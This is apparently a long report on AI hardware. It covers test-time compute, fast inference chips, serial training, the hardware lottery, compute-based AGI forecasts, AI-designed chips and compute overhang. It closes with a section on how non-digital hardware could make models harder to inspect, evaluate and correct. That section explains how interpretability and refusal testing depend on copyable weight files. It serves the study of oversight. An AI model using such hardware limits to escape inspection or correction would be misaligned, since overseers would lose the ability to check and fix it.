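Developers can also use more compute on a finished model, by letting it make more attempts at a problem or reason about it for longer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of puzzles with coloured grids, with 6 attempts per puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used 172 times as much compute. That is a gain of about 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a smaller model keep reasoning whenever it was about to stop, and its score on AIME'24 rose from 50% to 57%. That is two more correct answers on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence by itself. The same year, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned.

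A thousand GPUs can work on a thousand attempts at the same time. They are much less useful for making one attempt longer.

### Why more GPUs don't shorten a chain

Adding GPUs lets an operator generate more answers at once, but the tokens in each answer must still be generated in order, because each token depends on the ones before it. Splitting a model across several GPUs reduces the time per token only down to a limit, which was about 3.7 milliseconds in the example at the start of the report.

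Speculative decoding slightly eases the constraint of generating one token at a time. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would with a prompt. If the first three are right, the large model has produced several tokens in the time it usually takes to produce one. The speedup depends on how predictable the text is, and the checks must still run one after another.

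Several companies now sell chips for people who want a single answer quickly. In May 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras's wafers. According to Cerebras (2026), this was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs, and 23 times that of the median provider. Generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning would therefore take 1.7 minutes on the wafers, 11 minutes on the fastest GPU service and 39 minutes at the median provider. In August, OpenAI announced that Cerebras would also run GPT-5.6 Sol for selected customers (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and now offers it to customers, reporting a median of 3,431 tokens a second on a smaller model with a context of 100,000 tokens.

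| Hardware | Model and number of weights | Tokens per second for one user | Who reported the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taalas HC1 (hard-wired) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, not public | up to 750 | OpenAI |

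The rows don't rank the chips, because the models differ so much in size. On the same model, the 8-billion-weight Llama, The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens a second and Groq's earlier chip at about 600. Comparisons with GPUs also need care. StorageReview points out that the Groq 3 figure came from a private system before release, while its rivals' figures came from services open to customers. GPU operators can also choose to run a slower service because they earn more by serving many users together.

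The wafer's speed comes from memory on the chip, which it reads at 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times the H100's rate. Even if it read all trillion 4-bit weights of Kimi K2.6 for every token, that would take only 24 microseconds of the roughly 1,000 each token took. The memory bottleneck has nearly gone, but the model runs only 6.7 times as fast as on the best GPU service. Most of the time must now go on other work, such as passing results between layers and between wafers.

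### What fast chips give up

Cerebras's wafers hold far less memory than Nvidia GPUs that cost the same. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) compares 24 Cerebras systems with the five racks of GPUs that the same money would buy. The wafers hold about 1 terabyte in total and the racks hold about 100, so the GPUs can serve far more users and much longer conversations. At the time of the paper, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of context, and almost half of the 432,000 coding requests in the paper's sample were longer than that. Each wafer also has only 150 gigabytes a second of bandwidth to the outside, a sixth of what one recent Nvidia GPU has. A model that doesn't fit on one wafer therefore has to run as a pipeline, with some of its layers on each wafer, and every extra wafer adds a delay to every token.

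It will be hard to fit more memory on a wafer, because the fast memory cells used there have almost stopped shrinking. The second Cerebras wafer had 40 gigabytes of memory, and the third had only 44.

Nvidia's Groq chips have the same weakness, and it is worse because each has only 500 megabytes of memory. According to 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), a model with a trillion weights needs at least 2,000 of them, plus dozens of GPUs. By the same article's calculation, about 50 Taalas chips would be enough if the company's second chip holds 20 billion weights as planned.

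A model hard-wired into a chip can't be changed without making a new chip. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that Taalas needs to change only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for a new model, and that preparing the design for manufacture takes about two months. AMD reportedly wants customers to test a model on its GPUs and move it to Taalas chips once they are satisfied. That suits a company that runs one model for a year, but not a researcher who changes the weights every day.

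This speed doesn't change a model's answer to a single question with no deadline. It matters when a task is urgent, such as finding the cause of an outage, or when each experiment depends on the last. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and the company expects the faster service to fit several such rounds into a working day.

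The gain on whole tasks is smaller than the gain in tokens per second. OpenAI advertises up to 14 times its standard speed, but *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that office tasks from the GDP-Val test finished only 5.6 times as fast in Cerebras's own trial. The formula for partial speed-ups in the last section would give that result if generating tokens had taken 88% of the original time and other work, such as running programs, had taken the rest. Even a chip that generated tokens instantly would then speed up the tasks by a factor of less than 9.

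Er's other comparison is less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, in 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours. But these are different models, and the questions are independent of one another, so many copies of Claude could have worked on them at once and finished sooner.

Some customers value speed over a better model. Xie and colleagues' firm spent 80% of its AI budget in April 2026 on a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6, at six times the normal price. Many of the firm's engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode.

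### Training that rivals on GPUs could not repeat

Today's training suits GPUs because each step averages over a large batch of text, which thousands of chips can share. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern asks what would happen if a better method needed millions or billions of small steps in strict order. The method might train a network that has to read its text one token at a time, or use software to design each new example to suit the model at that point in training. A few dozen or a hundred GPUs could work on such a run, but the rest of a million-GPU data centre would be useless for it because each additional chip would only add delay.

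Now suppose one developer has a chip that takes 1 millisecond per training step, while the best GPU takes 50. The developer trains for half a year. A rival who wants to repeat the run on GPUs needs

$$0.5\ \text{years} \times 50 = 25\ \text{years}$$

No rival would try. They would have to buy fast chips themselves, find a wasteful way to do the work in parallel, or offer the leader their GPUs for running the finished model. Gwern thinks that Cerebras is the only company with the right kind of chip, and that a developer about to spend $100 billion on GPUs should spend at least $100 million on insurance, such as options to buy wafers later. Gwern puts the probability of such a shift below 25% and thinks developers will more likely reach advanced AI "the mundane way".

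The factor of 50 is the weakest number here. Gwern supports it with a Cerebras example in which a wafer solved equations over 200 times as fast per step as a CPU cluster, and with a 20-fold lead over H100s in running a 70-billion-weight model. Neither example measures training. If the true factor were the 6.7 that Artificial Analysis found for Kimi K2.6, the rival would need a little over three years, a serious but not hopeless delay. Training also needs far more memory than inference, and wafers have little memory. A large model would have to be spread over many wafers, and if the method handles one example at a time, only one wafer would be working at any moment.

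Rivals could also finish in about six and a half years instead of 25 if they replaced their GPUs as new ones came out and the time per step halved every two years. They might not need to repeat the run at all, because they could train their own models on the finished model's answers to millions of questions. This training can be done in the ordinary parallel way, so it wouldn't take decades, though such copies are usually somewhat worse than the original.

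The biggest uncertainty is whether a serial method would beat the parallel ones, given how much more compute the parallel ones can use. Nobody has shown one that does. But part of today's training is already serial, because in reinforcement learning a model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from it. If every update waited for an attempt of 100,000 tokens, 1,000 updates would take 21 days at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed of roughly 54 tokens a second, or a day and a half at 750 tokens a second. Developers avoid much of the wait by starting new attempts before the last update is ready, which means those attempts use slightly outdated weights.

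OpenAI has in effect bought some of the insurance that Gwern recommended, though for a different reason. Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI has committed to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity for running models. Cerebras says its clusters can also train them.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that chips also influence which methods researchers develop. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

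Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1960s and networks for recognising images by the 1980s. But CPUs were bad at the large matrix multiplications involved, and the special chips that a few groups built for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving. Meanwhile, most AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, which ran well on CPUs and had their own programming languages. Neural networks took off only after people began running them on GPUs, which were designed for graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

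This is a good example of hardware limiting AI, but hardware was not the only constraint. Neural networks also needed large collections of labelled pictures, which hardly existed before 2009, so better chips in 1990 would not have been enough.

Hooker worries that specialised chips make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Researchers could not easily get a chip that suited capsule networks. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million.

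### Did the transformer win on merit?

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, may owe part of its success to how well it suits chips that do many calculations at once. When it trains on a passage of 4,096 tokens, it can process them all at the same time, and only its layers, perhaps 80 of them, must run in sequence. The recurrent networks it replaced read one token at a time and update a memory after each, so the same passage takes 4,096 steps in a row. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, gave this difference as one of the design's advantages.

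The transformer also had advantages that didn't depend on hardware. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers with recurrent networks of the same size. The two were equally good at predicting the first tokens of a passage, but the recurrent networks stopped improving after about a hundred tokens, while the transformers kept benefiting from longer context. The networks were matched by number of weights, not computing time, so a different chip wouldn't have reversed the result.

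Recurrent networks have since made a partial comeback, in a form that suits GPUs. Suppose the memory *h* changes by the rule

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Two steps then combine into one of the same kind, since

$$h_2 = a_2 a_1 h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A GPU can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, processing 4,096 tokens in 12 rounds. This works only if *a* and *b* depend on the current token and not on the memory. In older recurrent networks, they depended on the memory too.

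That restriction limits what these networks can do. William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation, that Mamba, a well-known network of this type, can't keep track of five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single pass. Transformers can't either, but the older recurrent networks can. I would call this the clearest case of researchers giving up an ability to suit parallel chips. A reasoning model can regain the ability by writing down the order after every swap, but it then has to work one step at a time, which GPUs do slowly.

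The evidence that hardware held back a better approach is weaker for the other alternatives. Networks with zeros scattered among their weights run badly on GPUs, as the hardware lottery would predict. But Cerebras designed its wafers to skip scattered zeros, and its advertised speed includes an assumed eightfold saving from doing so. That hardware has existed for years, and these networks still haven't displaced ordinary ones. Spiking language models are also slow on GPUs, but the converted ones described in the section on neuromorphic chips usually lost accuracy too, which no chip would restore.

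GPUs seem well suited to text diffusion, although *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that current hardware may be holding it back. Diffusion models fill in many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds, which gives a GPU plenty of arithmetic to do for each weight it reads. In 2025 the company Inception reported more than 1,000 tokens a second from a diffusion model on an ordinary H100.

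### How to recognise a lost method

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. One way to look for such ideas is to compare methods by the number of operations they need instead of the time they take. Suppose a new method reaches the same loss as a transformer with a third of the operations, but uses 5% of a GPU's peak speed where the transformer uses 40%. Training then takes

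$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{40}{5} \approx 2.7$$

times as long, and any sensible developer will reject it. On a chip that suited both methods equally, it would be three times cheaper. Evidence of this sort would be convincing if the saving held or grew over several sizes of model, because many ideas work well in small networks and lose their advantage in large ones. The trouble is that somebody has to pay for the large runs on the wrong chip. Transformers also have years of careful tuning behind them, so a new method can look worse than it is.

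*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop methods for upcoming hardware instead of waiting for it, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Chip design and model design already influence each other in this way at the largest companies. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to design future models around the strengths of the Cerebras wafer.

AI that writes low-level code is lowering part of the barrier to unusual methods. These methods are slow largely because nobody has written good routines for them, and Hooker names the rare skills this takes as one of the obstacles. The AI agent that the Shenzhen team used on Huawei's chips sped up a normalisation routine far more than the main attention routines, probably because engineers had already put a lot of work into the attention routines. If AI generally speeds up neglected routines the most, unpopular methods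 have the most to gain, because nearly all of their routines are neglected.

However, better code can't change the chip's circuits. A method that reads scattered pieces of memory, or does little matrix multiplication, will leave most of a GPU idle no matter how well an AI writes the program. In the example above, raising the new method from 5% to 15% of peak speed would make it slightly faster than the transformer. Whether code alone can do that depends on why the method was slow.

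## Would a new kind of chip bring advanced AI sooner?

If a new chip did ten times as much calculation for the same money and every buyer switched to it at once, new purchases of AI computing power would jump about two and a half years ahead of their current trend. A real chip would arrive late and win only part of the market, so the gain would more likely be months. The gain would be much larger if growth in computing power from ordinary chips stalled, which hasn't happened yet.

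### How forecasts count hardware

Forecasters often ask when developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Many of their models turn the inputs to AI progress into one number, called effective compute. Using the factors in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it is

$$\text{effective compute} = S \times P \times R \times A$$

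where *S* is spending on hardware, *P* the number of operations a dollar buys, *R* the length of the training run, and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that in one year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, runs stay the same length, and better algorithms reach the same ability with a third of the operations. Effective compute then rises 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4-fold. A new kind of chip changes *P*, so in these models it has the same effect as a price cut on GPUs.

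The best-known model of this type is the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The lowest anchor was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, which is 10²⁴ operations if it does 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution. Cotra combined six anchors into one distribution, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford each amount, which gave a median of 2050.

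Cotra expected operations per dollar to grow exponentially and then level off. Her forecast didn't assume that AI would keep running on GPUs, and the possibility of new technologies such as optical computing was a main reason she expected the price of computation to fall so far by 2100.

The hardware side of Cotra's forecast has held up well. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on both spending and operations per dollar. The big miss was algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when Cotra had expected 30%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 243-fold and 3.7-fold, which differ by a factor of about 65, more than most people promise from a new chip.

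The lifetime anchor, the lowest one, also turned out to be too low, at least with the methods people used. According to Our World in Data, training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, over 900 times that anchor.

Current forecasting models rely less on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its model on trends measured in AI systems. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model counts both the compute used to train AI systems and the compute used to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. In most of the group's simulations, most progress towards AGI comes from software. Hardware still matters, though. When the group added experiment compute, which its earlier model had left out, its forecast for the full automation of coding became about a year later.

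*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives a simpler forecast with no hardware in it at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast in mid-2026, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that a speed-up of 20 times would correspond to an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A chip that needs three years to reach the market can't affect that forecast. (The full model does include trends in compute.)

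The assumption that future chips will resemble GPUs enters AI forecasts through their projections of compute. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, uses Nvidia's best GPUs as a stand-in for all AI chips. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes Tom Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's and doesn't tie hardware research to one chip design. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, object to forecasts that follow a single trend line. For example, memory bandwidth usually means the speed of the separate memory next to a GPU. Groq's chip, one of the fastest on the market, has no such memory and so scores zero on this measure. They accept that the assumption may not cause large errors before 2028.

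### What a tenfold gain is worth

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

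If a new chip is *k* times as good per dollar and takes a share *s* of spending, the computing power that people buy rises by a factor of 1 + *s*(*k* − 1). Dividing its logarithm by that of the yearly growth gives the number of years gained:

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln\big(1 + s(k-1)\big)}{\ln 2.5}$$

For a tenfold gain across all purchases, this is ln 10 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years. If the new chips make up only a tenth of purchases, the total rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times what it was, which gives 0.7 years.

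| Gain per dollar | 10% of purchases | 50% of purchases | All purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 0.2 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10× | 0.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 100× | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |

These figures apply to new purchases, and the chips already in data centres don't get faster. If the installed total is 1 and would normally grow to 2.5 within a year, purchases add 1.5. If those purchases provide ten times as much computing power, the total reaches 16, which is 6.4 times the normal figure and about two years ahead of trend. The rest of the tenfold gain takes longer to arrive. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the installed total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold gain would equal 1.9 years of growth.

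Being 2.5 years ahead on compute also isn't the same as being 2.5 years ahead on AI, because algorithms improve too. If they triple in efficiency every year, effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gain in hardware amounts to only 1.1 years of progress. But the extra chips would also let researchers run more experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes the growth of algorithmic efficiency *A* as

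$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* says how much more compute helps, and *β* how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* settles into growing *λ*/*β* times as fast in percentage terms. After a tenfold jump in *E*, algorithms improve faster for a while, until they too are about 2.5 years ahead of where they would have been. So the total gain starts at 1.1 years and creeps up towards 2.5.

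The gain gets that large only if compute limits research, as the paper assumes. If the number of good researchers is the limit, the gain stays near 1.1 years. The calculation also treats all operations as equally useful, so it wouldn't apply to the strictly serial training that Gwern describes.

### How long new chips take to spread

The AI chips that now compete with Nvidia's took years to become important, even though all of them are digital and come from ordinary chip factories. Google designed and deployed its first TPU in 15 months and was using it by 2015, but that version could run trained models but not train them. A version for training followed in 2017. In the third quarter of 2026, eleven years after the first TPU, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.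 Amazon announced Trainium in 2020, and Anthropic's large Trainium cluster began operating in 2025. Cerebras showed its first wafer in 2019 but did not get its large deal with OpenAI until 2026.

Even Nvidia's own improvements take years to spread. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, and that older generations of Nvidia chips fall below half of the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips about four years after their introduction.

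Manufacturing causes part of the delay. Dean expected AI chip production to grow only about 1.65-fold a year through 2027 because of shortages of the fast memory that sits beside a GPU and the packaging that joins the two. A chip that needs neither could add to the world's supply instead of displacing GPUs, which favours designs with all their memory on the chip. But some designs need their own factory processes. Shafiq and Biewer note that the Cerebras wafer became possible only because the manufacturer TSMC developed a process for it. Dean also expected the supply of silicon wafers to become the main limit after 2027, and chips with all their memory on board use a lot of silicon.

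A new chip also needs software and models that run well on it. Huawei's chips were already on sale when a Shenzhen team moved DeepSeek-V4 to them, but the team still had to triple the chips' useful speed before the hardware was worth using. A developer who switches to analog or spiking hardware may also have to retrain or convert the model and accept some loss of ability.

Meanwhile, GPUs keep improving. Dean used a trend in which performance per area of chip grows 1.35-fold a year, though this is only a rough guide to performance per dollar. If a chip ten times as good as today's GPUs takes three years to arrive, GPUs will by then be 1.35³ ≈ 2.5 times as good as they are now. The new chip's advantage will have shrunk to a factor of 4.1, which would bring AGI forward by 1.5 years if everybody switches and by three and a half months if a tenth of spending does. If developers reach AGI on GPUs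 during those three years, the new chip won't have brought it forward.

### Will advanced AI come on GPUs?

Jacob Cannell, who argued that the brain is close to the energy limits of conventional computers, expects early AGI to run on GPUs and later systems on brain-like chips that combine memory and processing. In his view, the end of Dennard scaling held back CPUs, GPUs will hit the next barrier, and only brain-like designs will get much further.

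In the comments on Cannell's post, Kokotajlo disputed the importance of energy, arguing that AGI has to do the work but doesn't have to use as little energy as a brain, just as an aeroplane doesn't have to use as little as a bird. Kokotajlo added that electricity was probably less than 10% of the cost of computing. Cannell replied that an AI that used 10,000 times as much energy as a person couldn't compete with people for work. By the end they largely agreed. Both expected the first AGI to run on something like GPUs, and neither thought a hundredfold disadvantage in energy would prevent it.

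The first half of Cannell's forecast looks right as of late 2026. The most capable AI systems all run on GPUs or similar chips, such as TPUs, and they have been proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The second half hasn't been tested yet. Nvidia and its rivals are still selling more computing power every year, though much of the growth comes from selling more chips. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute, 40% to 48% comes from using more chips.

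Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, doubts that hardware is much of an obstacle in the first place. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AGI as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed, once people know how to build it and have spent a few years making it efficient. The argument starts from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain:

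1. Byrnes thinks the low end of Carlsmith's range is right, at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, which an RTX 4090 can manage.
2. A program that does what the brain does, without imitating each neuron, should need far less. Byrnes suggests a hundredth, and admits to giving no justification for that number. The comparison is with multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is easy, unless you do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.
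3. The brain's learned information comes to at most about 100 billion bits once compressed. That is 12.5 gigabytes, and the card has 24.

If Byrnes is right, the world already has far more hardware than AGI needs, and a new chip would make little difference. I would doubt the third step first, because it puts what the brain has learned at a tiny fraction of what its synapses could hold. Present systems also give the argument little support. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, so storing them would take 21 of these cards even at 4 bits each. Byrnes could still be right, because his claim is about an algorithm that nobody has found yet, and software is becoming more efficient. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

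A cheaper chip could also help researchers invent AGI, even if the finished system could run on a desktop computer. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and they could afford more of them with cheaper chips. Byrnes answers that a university group or a startup might make the discovery on a small cluster. That has happened before in AI, but the experiments behind recent progress have mostly been expensive.

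Advocates of neuromorphic chips tend to think that energy or memory limits will cause GPUs to stall before AGI. Memory is a bottleneck, as discussed in earlier sections, but Nvidia and its rivals are making progress on it. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory, so if memory had stalled, that capacity should have grown more slowly than raw computing power.

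Energy use is large and growing. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. But a chip that saves energy doesn't necessarily save much money. Dean's forecast for 2026 was 700 watts and a total cost of $20,000 for the equivalent of one H100. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity costs

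$$0.7\ \text{kW} \times 35{,}040\ \text{hours} \times \$0.08 \approx \$2{,}000$$

or a tenth of the total, much as Kokotajlo guessed. A chip that cost the same to buy but used a tenth of the energy would cut the bill by 9%. By the formula above, that is worth about five weeks. The saving would count for far more in a place where a data centre can't get a bigger grid connection at any price, because the owner could then run ten times as many chips on the same supply. The owner would still have to pay for the chips.

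Money may run short before power does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists an estimate that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow for a while, but they can't keep increasing their spending at this rate indefinitely.

A new chip would be most valuable in that situation. If production stopped growing and the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in GPUs were the only remaining progress, a tenfold gain would equal ln 10 / ln 1.35 ≈ 7.7 years of progress instead of 2.5. In a scenario from the paper on compute slowdowns, based on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. So the neuromorphic advocates have a reasonable argument about the 2030s, provided that AGI hasn't arrived by then and their chips are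 cheaper as well as more efficient.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys suggest that AI researchers consider hardware very important to progress in AI. A 2016 survey told researchers that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and asked how much less progress there would have been if it had fallen by a factor of only 5, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked about halving each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, training data, funding and progress in algorithms. Respondents expected the largest loss of progress from halving the fall in computing costs.

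The forecasting equation gives hardware prices a smaller direct role. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If algorithms also tripled in efficiency each year, effective compute grew about 130-billion-fold in a decade. Hardware four times as expensive would have cut that growth by a factor of 4, which is only 5% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Respondents may have reasonably assumed that nobody would have invested so much if computing had stayed expensive. They may also not have thought about the question for long. The AI Futures group points out that in the same 2023 survey, the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI.

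We can't learn much about new kinds of chip from this, because the questions were about price. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) says that nobody knows how an AGI's performance would change with more hardware.

### AI that designs chips

AI could speed up its own progress by designing better chips, which would allow better AI, which would design even better chips. Parts of this loop already exist. Shafiq and Biewer report a 2026 conversation in which Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that moving the company's library of basic circuit blocks to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. He said an AI tool called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, with results at least as good as the human designs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to cut the design of a whole chip from about 18 months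 to weeks. A startup called Ricursive Intelligence has raised $335 million to automate chip design.

A loop that runs through software alone is much faster. When an AI finds a better algorithm, a company can use it on the chips it already owns as soon as it has trained a new model. The AI Futures group recently added that training time to its forecasting model, which made very fast progress less likely. With a better chip, the company still has to manufacture it and install it in a data centre. Suppose the design takes 18 months and these later steps take another year. If AI cuts the design to one month, the total falls from 30 months to 13. The remaining year is mostly manufacturing and construction, which AI can't shorten without changing the factories and building sites.

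Better layouts may not add much performance either. When Romeo Dean projected the performance of Nvidia's Rubin GPU from the generation before it, the newer manufacturing process contributed a factor of 1.7, the larger chip 1.2, and everything else 1.1. Even with AI helping to design chips in 2027, the forecast was that the average new chip would reach 2.4 times the H100's efficiency, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. Cheap design would probably matter more for unusual chips. If designing one took weeks and cost little, a company could afford to make a chip for a method that few people use, and AI could also write its software.

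The evidence up to late 2026 favours the software loop. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. The output of chip factories has not grown at a comparable rate.

Forecasters mostly account for the hardware loop by adjusting their results afterwards. The AI Futures model, for example, leaves it out. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of its authors, raised the probability of going from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because automated hardware research and production might start to have an effect within a year or so. Lifland did not make the same adjustment to the date of automated coding, which seems right because the hardware loop needs capable AI to start and then takes time.

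### A surplus of compute

Some people worry about the reverse order, in which the chips come first and the algorithms later. If the world has far more computing power than AGI turns out to need, whoever finds the right algorithm could run many copies, or a much larger version, almost immediately. This surplus is often called a compute overhang or hardware overhang. AI Impacts gives it as one reason some people expect AI to jump quickly from below human level to far above it.

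Some forecasters conclude that it would be safer to discover AGI algorithms early, while there are fewer chips to run them on. Byrnes gives this argument little weight because, if a gaming PC is enough to run AGI, the surplus of compute has existed for years and waiting can't add much to the danger. Kokotajlo takes the surplus more seriously and suspects that if AGI comes late, progress after it will be extremely fast, because so much compute will have piled up.

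The chips that existed in January 2026, running at 40% of their peak speed, could have done all the calculations for GPT-6 Astra's training in under two days, if anyone could have connected them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of this hardware serves other purposes, so a company with a much better algorithm could try to buy or rent some of it. But the chips are already in use, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The company would have to outbid existing users, which takes time and money, though an AGI might earn enough to pay for it.

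A new kind of chip could make the surplus larger or smaller, depending on how flexible the chip is. Cheap general-purpose chips would add to the surplus, but Taalas chips wouldn't, because they can't run a new algorithm. If the best algorithm needed hardware that GPUs can't imitate efficiently, whoever discovered it would have little use for the millions of GPUs already installed and would have to wait for factories to make the new chips.

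## Would other hardware make AI harder to inspect and correct?

Some other hardware would make AI harder to inspect and correct, depending mainly on whether a system's learned weights exist as a file that people can load onto another machine. If they do, as with most digital chips, developers can inspect the model much as they do now, and usually correct it too. If the weights exist only as physical properties of one device, most current methods for inspecting and correcting AI stop working. Nobody has yet had to inspect a powerful AI on such hardware, so this concern rests largely on argument.

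### What a file of weights allows

A GPU stores weights as exact digital numbers. A developer can save them, copy them, compare two versions number by number, and reload an old version if a new one behaves badly. Interpretability, evaluation and retraining rely on this.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its outputs. They record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. One unit usually takes part in many unrelated patterns, so its activity means little by itself. To separate the patterns, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce a layer's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. Many of the second network's units respond to one recognisable thing. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a pattern that appears whenever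 a network receives pictures of clowns.

On a GPU, recording what each layer of a model outputs takes almost no time. If a model has 80 layers and each outputs 8,192 16-bit numbers per token, the recording takes up 1.3 megabytes per token. An H100 can write that to its memory in about 0.4 microseconds, while producing the token takes milliseconds. Saved copies of a model's weights also let researchers compare it with an earlier version. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses autoencoders to study what reinforcement learning changes, which requires the weights from before and after it.

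Evaluating a model depends on being able to copy it exactly. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. A model that complied with one in 1,000 such requests on average would have only a 5% chance of doing this. The testers can split the requests among a hundred GPUs, and the conclusion holds for every later copy, apart from the rounding differences and chip-specific bugs described earlier.

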